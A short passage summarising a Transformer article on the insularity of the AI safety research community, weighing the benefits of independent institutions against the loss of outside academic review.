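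Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided some of academia's faults but may also have lost some of its strengths. One such strength is review by people who do not share the author's friends or funders. Universities could provide more such review, but their reviewers tend to mark down unfamiliar work. In 2015 few academics were studying the risks of AI, and waiting for more to become interested would have left much of the early research undone.
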